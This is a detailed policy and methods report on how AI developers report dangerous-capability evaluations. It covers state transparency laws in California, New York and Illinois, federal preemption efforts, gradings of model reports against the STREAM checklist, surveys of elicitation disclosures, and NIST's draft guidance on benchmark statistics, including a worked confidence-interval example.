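A company does not have to publish a transparency report for models it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, but they reach a government body before release, whereas the EU Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market.

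#### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, these explanations should usually let readers tell whether information was withheld for commercial or security reasons.

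The developer does not have to show the unredacted text to anyone, so no independent party confirms that its justification for a redaction is true. STREAM, by contrast, calls for an attestation. The duty to explain also applies only to redactions. If a developer leaves the elicitation method out of a summary, it probably does not have to explain the omission, because the law does not require the method and so nothing has been redacted.

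#### Enforcement

Only the state Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers and sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

The most useful provision for test results may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. For example, a company would risk a penalty if it published a low score from a model with its safeguards on, claimed that the model lacked the tested capability, and did not disclose a high score with the safeguards off. The penalty would be for the claim, as the law does not require the company to publish either score.

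Before the state could enforce the law, somebody would have to learn about the second test. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The objection is fair, because the state has no routine access to the full results. But SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report violations, and they are the most likely to know about an unpublished score.

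### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment rewriting it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the rewritten text, follows SB 53 closely, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same four summaries and the same redaction rules. It covers models that developers build, release or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, but the transparency report has no such requirement.

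A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, giving their ownership and contact details but not their test results. The office also receives the summaries of risks from internal use. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

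New York's office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples, such as sending frameworks to the office, do not mention test methods, but the list is not exhaustive. New York could therefore probably require sample sizes, baselines or a standard form by regulation. Neither California nor Illinois gives an agency comparable power over the contents of the transparency report.

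An earlier New York State Senate draft, S. 6953-A, was much stricter about testing. It would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. It didn't require developers to publish the records, but a developer that had to keep them could not have claimed that a fuller public account was too much work. The draft also included annual audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

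The replication clause is not in the 2026 text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines.

A later New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373*, would bring back outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks. It would also let the state decide how much access these verifiers get, what their reports must include at minimum, and which redactions are allowed in the summaries. FastDemocracy's bill tracker (*S 10373*, 2026) lists the bill's last action as referral to a committee on 15 May 2026.

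### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definitions, four summaries and grounds for redaction as SB 53.

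The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on 1 January 2028. It gives no separate start date for transparency reports. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, most of the act starts in 2027. If that includes the reports, large developers will have to summarise assessments made under their frameworks a year before Illinois requires them to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires a framework.

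Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then collect and compare them automatically, but the act doesn't set a common format, so one developer's file might have a field for each test while another's contains a single block of text.

#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it published. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

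The audit report must state:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations with the reasons for them
- how good the developer's internal controls are, including whether it gave senior staff real responsibility
- who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest
- how the auditor carried out the audit, and what kind of information it reviewed

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can ask to see the report, but the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds.

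An auditor checks whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether its tests were good. The auditor can check specific promises, such as five attempts per question, fine-tuning and a comparison with virologists, but has little to check if the framework promises only "rigorous testing". Developers therefore have an incentive to write vague frameworks unless regulators or the public object to them.

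The audit could be more useful for checking redactions. The section the auditor reviews requires developers to justify them, and the auditor can read the unredacted text. Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states that requires an outsider to check whether a developer's reasons for withholding information are sound. But the check could come many months after the model's release because audits are annual.

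The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to commission an audit counts as a violation.

### Methodological detail and outside standards

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| What a large developer publishes about tests | Summaries of risk assessments, results and third-party involvement | The same | The same, in machine-readable form |
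| Scoring, elicitation or baselines | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Who receives the transparency report | The public | The public | The public |
| Who receives assessments of internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
| Independent check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |
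| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws names a reporting standard for evaluations. All three require a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, but the developer chooses which ones. California and Illinois encourage, but explicitly do not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The auditing standards that Illinois mentions govern how the auditor works, not how a developer reports a test.

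The findings at the start of SB 53 state that some developers' reporting is not "consistent and sufficient" and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The New York text has a nearly identical passage. The summaries are mandatory, but it is odd, given these findings, that two developers could comply with reports that have almost nothing in common.

A separate Illinois bill would treat certain developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice. SB 315 has no such provision, but it lets a developer comply through a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated, if the federal rules include equivalent independent audits.

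### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025, before SB 53 passed, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

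The administration also intervened in Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill with the same computing threshold as SB 53. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, and it died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

None of these actions repealed a state law, though Congress could do so. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have blocked state rules for three years. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the bill would stop states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning risk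 disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. All three state laws require risk disclosure, and Illinois's also requires outside audits.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would instead set a federal minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. The full text was not public by the end of the month. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may still move faster than Congress. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate on 1 December, Fiefia said he would bring his Utah bill back, while the head of a technology trade group argued for a single national standard.

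A federal minimum would require someone to decide which law is more protective. That would be difficult if, for example, Congress required detailed test results but no audit, while Illinois required an audit and only summaries of the results.

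## Published model reports checked against the standards, from October 2025

STREAM is voluntary and the state laws require only summaries, so developers still decide how much of their testing method to publish. In October 2025 three of STREAM's authors, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, measured how much of it three leading developers had published. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, grades every chemical and biological benchmark in three model reports. Other groups have since examined more companies and more kinds of test, in less depth.

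### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded OpenAI's report on o3 (16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). To qualify, a report had to be public, cover a model that was among the most advanced at its release, and contain something that could be graded against STREAM. The company also had to have voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. For practical reasons, the researchers limited the review to three reports, one per company.

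The graded reports were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or one with too little about chemical and biological tests to be worth grading. The rest of the industry would presumably have scored worse.

Two of the three researchers graded most tests separately, noting the relevant passages and a brief reason for each grade, and then all three met to resolve disagreements. They sent the agreed grades and reasons to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. Because time was short, only one researcher graded the Gemini report before the group meeting.

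For each of the 23 criteria that can apply to a single test, the researchers took the best mark that any of the three reports earned on any test. The best mark was full compliance for eight criteria, partial compliance for another eight, and below the minimum for the remaining seven.

That tally combines the best parts of three documents, and individual tests did much worse:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly satisfied |
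|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, with written answers | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology test and weapons-knowledge proxy (its joint best) | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because not every criterion applies to every test. The counts include half marks, so a report that partly satisfied 11 criteria could still omit much of the information required under each.

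#### Facts that one company gave and another left out

All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores and no confidence intervals. Reports that left out the number of questions or the experts' average could have added them with almost no effort, because both were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

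In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and its chart showed a modest improvement on each test. Reed and colleagues added the published expert scores to the same chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of the original chart could not have learned from it that the model roughly matched or beat specialists on all six.

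In one of those six comparisons, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did, so the new chart probably exaggerates the model's lead on that test. The researchers point this out under their chart.

#### Items that no report supplied

The researchers single out three of the seven criteria that no report met: an example question, a detailed enough description of elicitation, and a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

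Anthropic's report gave no example from one of its tests, a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report said the questions covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or how precise its answers had to be. One redacted question would have made most of this clear. In a 2024 study of biological threats, OpenAI had already published questions with the most sensitive details removed.

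OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to meeting the criterion on which results would change a conclusion. OpenAI already used "indicative thresholds" internally to help judge whether a model had reached a risk level, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. But neither company explained how results would combine into a higher risk rating.

### One virology test in two formats

OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as the earlier o1. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which helped build the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later ran both models in that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

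A reader who saw only the first pair of figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may be saturated, meaning that a more capable model no longer scores higher on it. Faulty questions can cause saturation at scores well below 100%.

The harder format can separate two models that the easier one can't. Suppose each question lists five statements and a model's errors are independent. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time gets all five right on 35% of questions, while one that is correct 85% of the time does so on 44%. The four-point gain in accuracy per statement raises the score by nine points, but it might make little difference in the easier format, where a model only has to find the one statement it is surest of.

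The single-answer score hid the progress between the two models and also exaggerated the lead of the newer one, o3, over human experts. That score, 59%, is nearly three times the experts' average of about 22%, but the experts were tested in the harder format, in which o3 scored 44%, about twice their average.

OpenAI deserves only part of the blame. It disclosed in its report that it had used the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. But OpenAI didn't explain how the format might affect the result, as it did for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers. The format may also not account for the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

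### How far the grades can be trusted

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded the reports with a checklist they had helped write. They may have read ambiguous passages with their own intentions in mind, and with another checklist the grades would have depended on other facts. Publishing their reasons for each grade and inviting the companies to object reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades show what developers published without the checklist and are not evidence that developers rejected it. The sample is also small and covers about ten weeks of releases. Reed and colleagues say their findings may not represent current practice, and their impression is that reports have become more detailed over time.

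The grades also leave out red teaming and uplift studies. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. The grades therefore cover most of Google DeepMind's evidence but perhaps less than half of Anthropic's, so a poor grade for Anthropic's benchmarks is weaker evidence about its overall case. The shares covered by the grades are probably somewhat higher than these figures, because Epoch AI counted only closed questions marked automatically, while STREAM also covers written answers marked by people.

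Reed and his co-authors asked others to repeat the exercise on newer models. Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of any later report.

### Elicitation in the reports of nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published broader but less detailed evidence. In November 2025 it listed the elicitation techniques mentioned in each of eight companies' latest model reports, using the rule in Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code as its standard. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the exercise in July with newer models and added the French company Mistral.

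| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, revised prompts, low-refusal versions | Claude Opus 4.7: repeated attempts, extended thinking, tools, scaffolding, low-refusal versions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: repeated attempts and tools; other techniques without saying in which tests | GPT-5.5: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, low-refusal versions |
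| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompt design | Gemini 3.1 Pro: extended thinking; other techniques in a report on an earlier model |
| Meta | Llama 4: nothing | Muse Spark: repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, low-refusal versions |
| xAI | Grok 4: nothing | Grok 4.1: versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek | R1: nothing | V4: nothing |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6: nothing | GLM-5: nothing |
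| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: nothing | Qwen 3.5 Max: nothing |
| Mistral | Not included | Mistral Large 3: nothing |

Meta's reporting changed the most. It published one sentence on CBRN testing of Llama 3.1, but about 19 pages on chemical and biological tests in its Muse Spark report. It rated Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them, the kind of paired result that Bowen and colleagues had asked for.

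Meta did not sign the EU Code, while Mistral and xAI signed at least part of it, so a signature is a poor guide to what a company tells the public about elicitation. Publishing little about elicitation does not necessarily breach the Code, which requires these details only in the confidential Model Report.

#### Mentioning a technique and describing it

A company gets an entry in the table for merely mentioning a technique, which is a much lower standard than STREAM's. Google DeepMind would also lose credit under STREAM because most of the detail is in its report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

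Results can be hard to compare even when companies publish numbers. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on a single attempt at one set of hacking challenges, based on ten trials of each challenge. OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.5 would succeed at least once in 12 attempts at its own hacking challenges. A model that solves a challenge on one attempt in ten would score 10% on the first measure and about 72% on the second. Meta gave results for various numbers of attempts from one to 30, which makes its scores easier to compare with either company's.

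#### Biology tests in the 2026 reports

The 2026 reports fill some of the gaps that Righetti and his co-authors criticized. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the GPT-5.5 report lists 108 written ProtocolQA questions and an expert baseline, which the o1-preview report lacked. Nineteen of the experts had doctorates. Another OpenAI test has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols. Twelve experts took it, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

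Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the same version of their model that they had tested in their final round of safety testing. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing but described the changes. These reports make it clearer than the o1-preview report did which version the scores came from.

Progress on stating what results would change the verdict is harder to see. OpenAI did measure GPT-5.5 against thresholds it had set beforehand, and the model fell below them on the tests most relevant to OpenAI's highest level of biological risk. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 had passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the corresponding protections anyway. This was cautious, but readers can't tell what score would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace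 its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. These recommendations concern the companies' safety frameworks, but a model report can't cite a clear threshold if the framework doesn't set one.

Four companies described no chemical or biological tests. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not mention any. Z.ai told the institute that it had released the version it tested, but published no details of the tests.

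#### Outside checks

For the 2026 models, the Future of Life Institute found no company that had commissioned independent experts to check its dangerous capability tests and how it interpreted the results. Four of the nine companies let outsiders run their own tests before release. These tests are valuable, but a group that runs its own hacking challenges, for example, can't confirm that the developer scored its biology tests correctly.

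Outside testers also had little time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. Three weeks is 15 business days. Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The institute relies on public documents and the companies' answers to its survey, and it can't verify either. It acknowledges that a company that publishes nothing may have poor practices or may just be secretive. Its table is therefore weak evidence of how well companies test, though it is good evidence of what they publish.

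### Benchmark reporting beyond dangerous capabilities

The studies above cover at most nine companies. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers benchmark results of all kinds, few of which concern weapons or hacking. Its public tool combines scores from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers with information about each model and benchmark. The abstract reports 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, but the main text gives 101,955 results.

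Much of the work was matching results that belonged together. The same model might appear as "gpt-4" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and a benchmark might have several versions and sub-tests. The tool classifies each score by benchmark family, composite index (if any), benchmark, section and scoring rule. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the MATH benchmark to an outside index's result for the advanced section of one version, MATH-500.

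The tool then checks four things about each result: whether someone else could rerun the test, how much documentation there is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Unlike STREAM, it assigns no grades. Readers who don't want technical detail get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

#### Missing settings

Reuel and colleagues counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the limit on response length from 95.6%. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, none of the results included the evaluation plan or its limits.

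The corpus had scores from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, while the third-party entries included 16.6% of them on average.

The tool takes some of its results from leaderboards, which may omit settings that a developer gave in its full report, so some of the missing information may be available there. Reuel and colleagues reply that any platform drawing on the same sources would have the same gaps. They are right about the sources, but this doesn't show that the developers withheld the settings.

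#### Thin documentation

The median benchmark had documentation for three of the 28 fields that the researchers looked for, or 10.7%. (STREAM also has 28 criteria, by coincidence.) Nearly every result came with a score and a type of score, but information about the benchmark's purpose or limits was often missing, and no benchmark had a link to a preregistration.

This finding is weaker than it looks because the tool takes its benchmark descriptions from cards that another system generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark therefore has no card, and most of its fields may be empty for that reason alone. The 10.7% depends on how many benchmarks the card-making system covered as well as on the quality of the original documentation.

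#### Few second opinions

For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for random variation. Two careful runs of a 50-question test could easily differ by more than that, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance.

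Changing the test can also change the score. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change over time. The warning is about tests of how safely the model responds, but the two virology formats show that it applies to capability tests too.

Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% of agent benchmarks and 12.5% of general ones. This is only modestly reassuring for dangerous capability testing, because outsiders can run public benchmarks but not a company's private set of weapons questions, unless the company shares it.

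### Who uses STREAM

No developer appears to have published a model report that cites STREAM or fills in its template. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) and the May 2026 guidance on randomised trials both cite it, and Reuel and colleagues list it among earlier reporting frameworks that cover part of what a reader needs. These citations show that evaluation researchers know about the checklist, but not that it has changed what any company publishes.

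The newer reports include more of the items on the STREAM checklist, such as the number of questions, details of experts and repeated attempts. It is hard to attribute this to the checklist, because the EU Code calls for some of the same information, outside critics have been asking for it since 2024, and developers can see what their competitors publish. However, a company might use the checklist internally without saying so, since people at AI companies advised on STREAM.

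Reuel and colleagues offer one explanation for the slow uptake. They argue that forms that evaluators fill in by hand duplicate the work of writing a model report, and that few people have adopted such forms in the past. Their own tool collects information that is already public and asks developers for almost nothing new.

This works well for a public mathematics benchmark but poorly for a weapons test. Software can collect a published temperature setting, but not an example question, an account of elicitation or a threshold that the developer has kept private. The developer has to choose to disclose those, and the three reports from spring 2025 fell short on these items.

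## NIST's drafts on benchmark testing and statistics, 2026

The state laws require large developers to describe how they use national standards, but do not name a standard for reporting a test. In early 2026 NIST published two documents that could serve as such a standard. NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance on running and reporting automated benchmark tests, and NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics behind the scores. Both apply to benchmarks in general and cover uncertainty figures, which OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their virology results in spring 2025.

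### Who wrote AI 800-2, and for whom

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, released the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026. In June 2025, CAISI succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which wrote NIST AI 800-1. According to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices reflect both CAISI's experience of testing models with leading US companies and measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

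CAISI wrote mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that deploy AI systems. It also wanted comments from people who read evaluation reports, such as procurement specialists. Adoption is voluntary, but if a developer promised in its safety framework to follow the guidance, Illinois's auditors would have specific practices to check.

The draft covers only automated benchmarks, which software can run and mark without a person taking part in each task, so uplift studies are outside its scope. CAISI considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that they cannot answer every question. The draft describes them as working best on structured, verifiable tasks that stay the same over time, and less well on tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks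 Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

CAISI has since become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the name on its NIST web page by late November 2026. The change follows a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The centre still makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

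### Choosing and running a benchmark

The draft has three stages and a glossary. In the first stage, evaluators define what they want to measure (Practice 1.1) and choose benchmarks that measure it (Practice 1.2). They should record the intended use of the result, what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the ability directly or only by proxy. For example, a developer might use multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols to test whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. It would record the questions as a proxy for laboratory help, which makes it harder to present a score as proof of safety or danger.

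CAISI regards this mismatch as a general problem. One example in NIST's list of open questions in AI measurement is claims about a model's mathematical reasoning that rest on its accuracy on maths problems. CAISI says its own cybersecurity and biosecurity evaluations depend on research into such questions.

The second stage, Practices 2.1 to 2.4, covers running the test, including designing the procedure, tracking the results and looking for bugs. Some of CAISI's design principles conflict. Giving every model the same prompts and tools makes their scores comparable, but tuning them to each model comes closer to what a determined user could get out of it, which matters more for a dangerous capability test. Comparison is also harder because a model may score higher simply from using more computing power to reason.

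CAISI treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model that can search the web may find the test's answers there. The choice is harder in dangerous capability tests, because a real attacker would have internet access and a test without it is less realistic. A developer could run the test both with and without access and publish both scores.

Evaluators should also document the settings they used, including the number of trials, or how many times the model attempts each question. The draft presents this number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also discusses sensitivity analysis, which means changing a setting, such as the prompt's wording, to see how far the score moves.

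### The reporting stage, practice by practice

The third stage has three practices, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes in some detail.

| Practice | What evaluators should report | What it would add to a bare score of 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Statistical analysis | Confidence intervals or standard errors | A range, such as 48% to 74% |
| 3.2 Sharing details and data | Details of the evaluation and, where possible, results for each question and transcripts | Which questions the model got wrong, and whether it refused any |
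| 3.3 Qualified claims | Conclusions that stay within what the benchmark tested | "On this test, with one attempt and no tools" |

#### Statistics

Practice 3.1, which draws on Technical Note 1900, NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty, identifies two sources of variation in a benchmark score. A model's answers are partly random, so it may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. The score also depends on which questions the benchmark includes, since the model might have done better or worse on others of the same kind. Evaluators add the two sources of variation together.

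CAISI warns that this calculation may leave out other sources of uncertainty, such as the prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works. A score of 62% with a narrow interval could still rise to 75% with a better prompt, so a report that gives an interval still needs to describe elicitation.

#### Details, results and transcripts

CAISI's Practice 3.2 goes beyond STREAM, which requires an example question and answer, by suggesting that evaluators consider publishing item-level results (the score on every question) alongside the average. These results, grouped by virus, would expose the dangerous peaks that Righetti worried an average could hide.

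CAISI calls releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did in a test, an emerging practice. Transcripts would give the public the kind of evidence that the AI Office gets from the random samples under the EU Code. They can also reveal that the model found an answer online. If evaluators released transcripts routinely, outsiders could check many of the facts that developers should state under STREAM.

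#### Limits on claims

Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should not generalise beyond the benchmark's scope. For example, they can report that a model scored below experts on 50 virology questions, but should not conclude from this that it cannot help with virology. Likewise, a developer should not present a high score on textbook questions as evidence that a model could guide somebody through making a weapon.

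### What the draft offers for dangerous capability tests

Slides from NIST (2026) list two kinds of capability test that CAISI runs itself: automated tests of software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and national security evaluations in cyber, chemical and biological domains. The draft's advice on objectives, settings and uncertainty suits both.

The draft's advice on high-stakes assessments is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Practice 1.1 describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice and notes that high-stakes assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behaviour. This supports reporting the maximum as well as the mean for a weapons test, as STREAM does.

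Practice 3.2 is harder to apply to weapons tests, because a transcript of a model correctly answering a question about a pathogen may be hazardous, and publishing the questions would spoil the test. ISED, which cites the draft and describes its advice as consistent with it, separates what evaluators can tell the public from what they should give to trusted governments or the model's developer. For hazardous datasets, it suggests that evaluators publish how they created and checked the questions, possibly with invented examples. A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing a score for each question under a harmless label, such as "cell culture, question 14", and giving the transcripts to a government institute. This would take little work and would let outsiders recalculate the average and its interval.

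The practices also cover measurement more than the decisions based on it. Whether a score of 62% is alarming depends on the threat model, expert baselines and thresholds, and NIST covers managing misuse risk in AI 800-1. A developer would also need something like STREAM to connect the score to its conclusion about risk.

### Two meanings of accuracy in AI 800-3

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, took up a problem that Practice 3.1 raises, which is what the uncertainty in a score is uncertainty about. NIST published their report as AI 800-3 in February 2026. They distinguish two quantities:

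- **Benchmark accuracy** is how well a model performs on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- **Generalized accuracy** is how well it would perform on the wider population of questions like those in the benchmark.

Evaluators often report one percentage without saying whether it means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The percentage may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of the model's answers. Generalized accuracy also has uncertainty from the choice of questions.

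The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is to average the scores across questions and estimate the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who wants benchmark accuracy should use a method that measures only the variation in answers between runs.

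Whether a comparison uses benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change its conclusion. Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such cases, one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but the evidence does not show that it would be better at similar ones.

A developer testing for dangerous capabilities nearly always needs generalized accuracy. With a 50-question virology test, for example, the concern is that an attacker will ask the model other questions of the same kind.

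### The interval for 31 right answers out of 50

The invented entry at the start, 62% on a 50-question test, shows how much this matters. A common way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion is the Wilson method, which needs only the score (p = 0.62), the number of questions (n = 50) and a constant for 95% confidence (z = 1.96). The middle and half-width of the interval are:

middle = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

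half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With the numbers filled in:

1. z²/n is 3.84 ÷ 50, or 0.0768, so both formulas divide by 1.0768.
2. The middle is (0.62 + 0.0384) ÷ 1.0768, or 0.611.
3. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0.00471 + 0.00038) ÷ 1.0768, or 0.130.
4. The interval runs from 0.481 to 0.741, or about 48% to 74%.

The simpler method in AI 800-3 gives almost the same range, 48% to 76%. The Wilson method works better for extreme scores. If a model got all 50 questions wrong, the simpler method would give an interval of zero width, as though the model could never answer such a question. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to about 7%, which better reflects the uncertainty that remains after 50 failures.

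#### What the interval assumes

The range of 48% to 74% is an estimate of generalized accuracy. The calculation assumes that the 50 questions are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and that, once the model's general level is known, the result on one question doesn't help predict the result on another. If both assumptions hold, ranges calculated this way contain the true figure about 95 times in 100.

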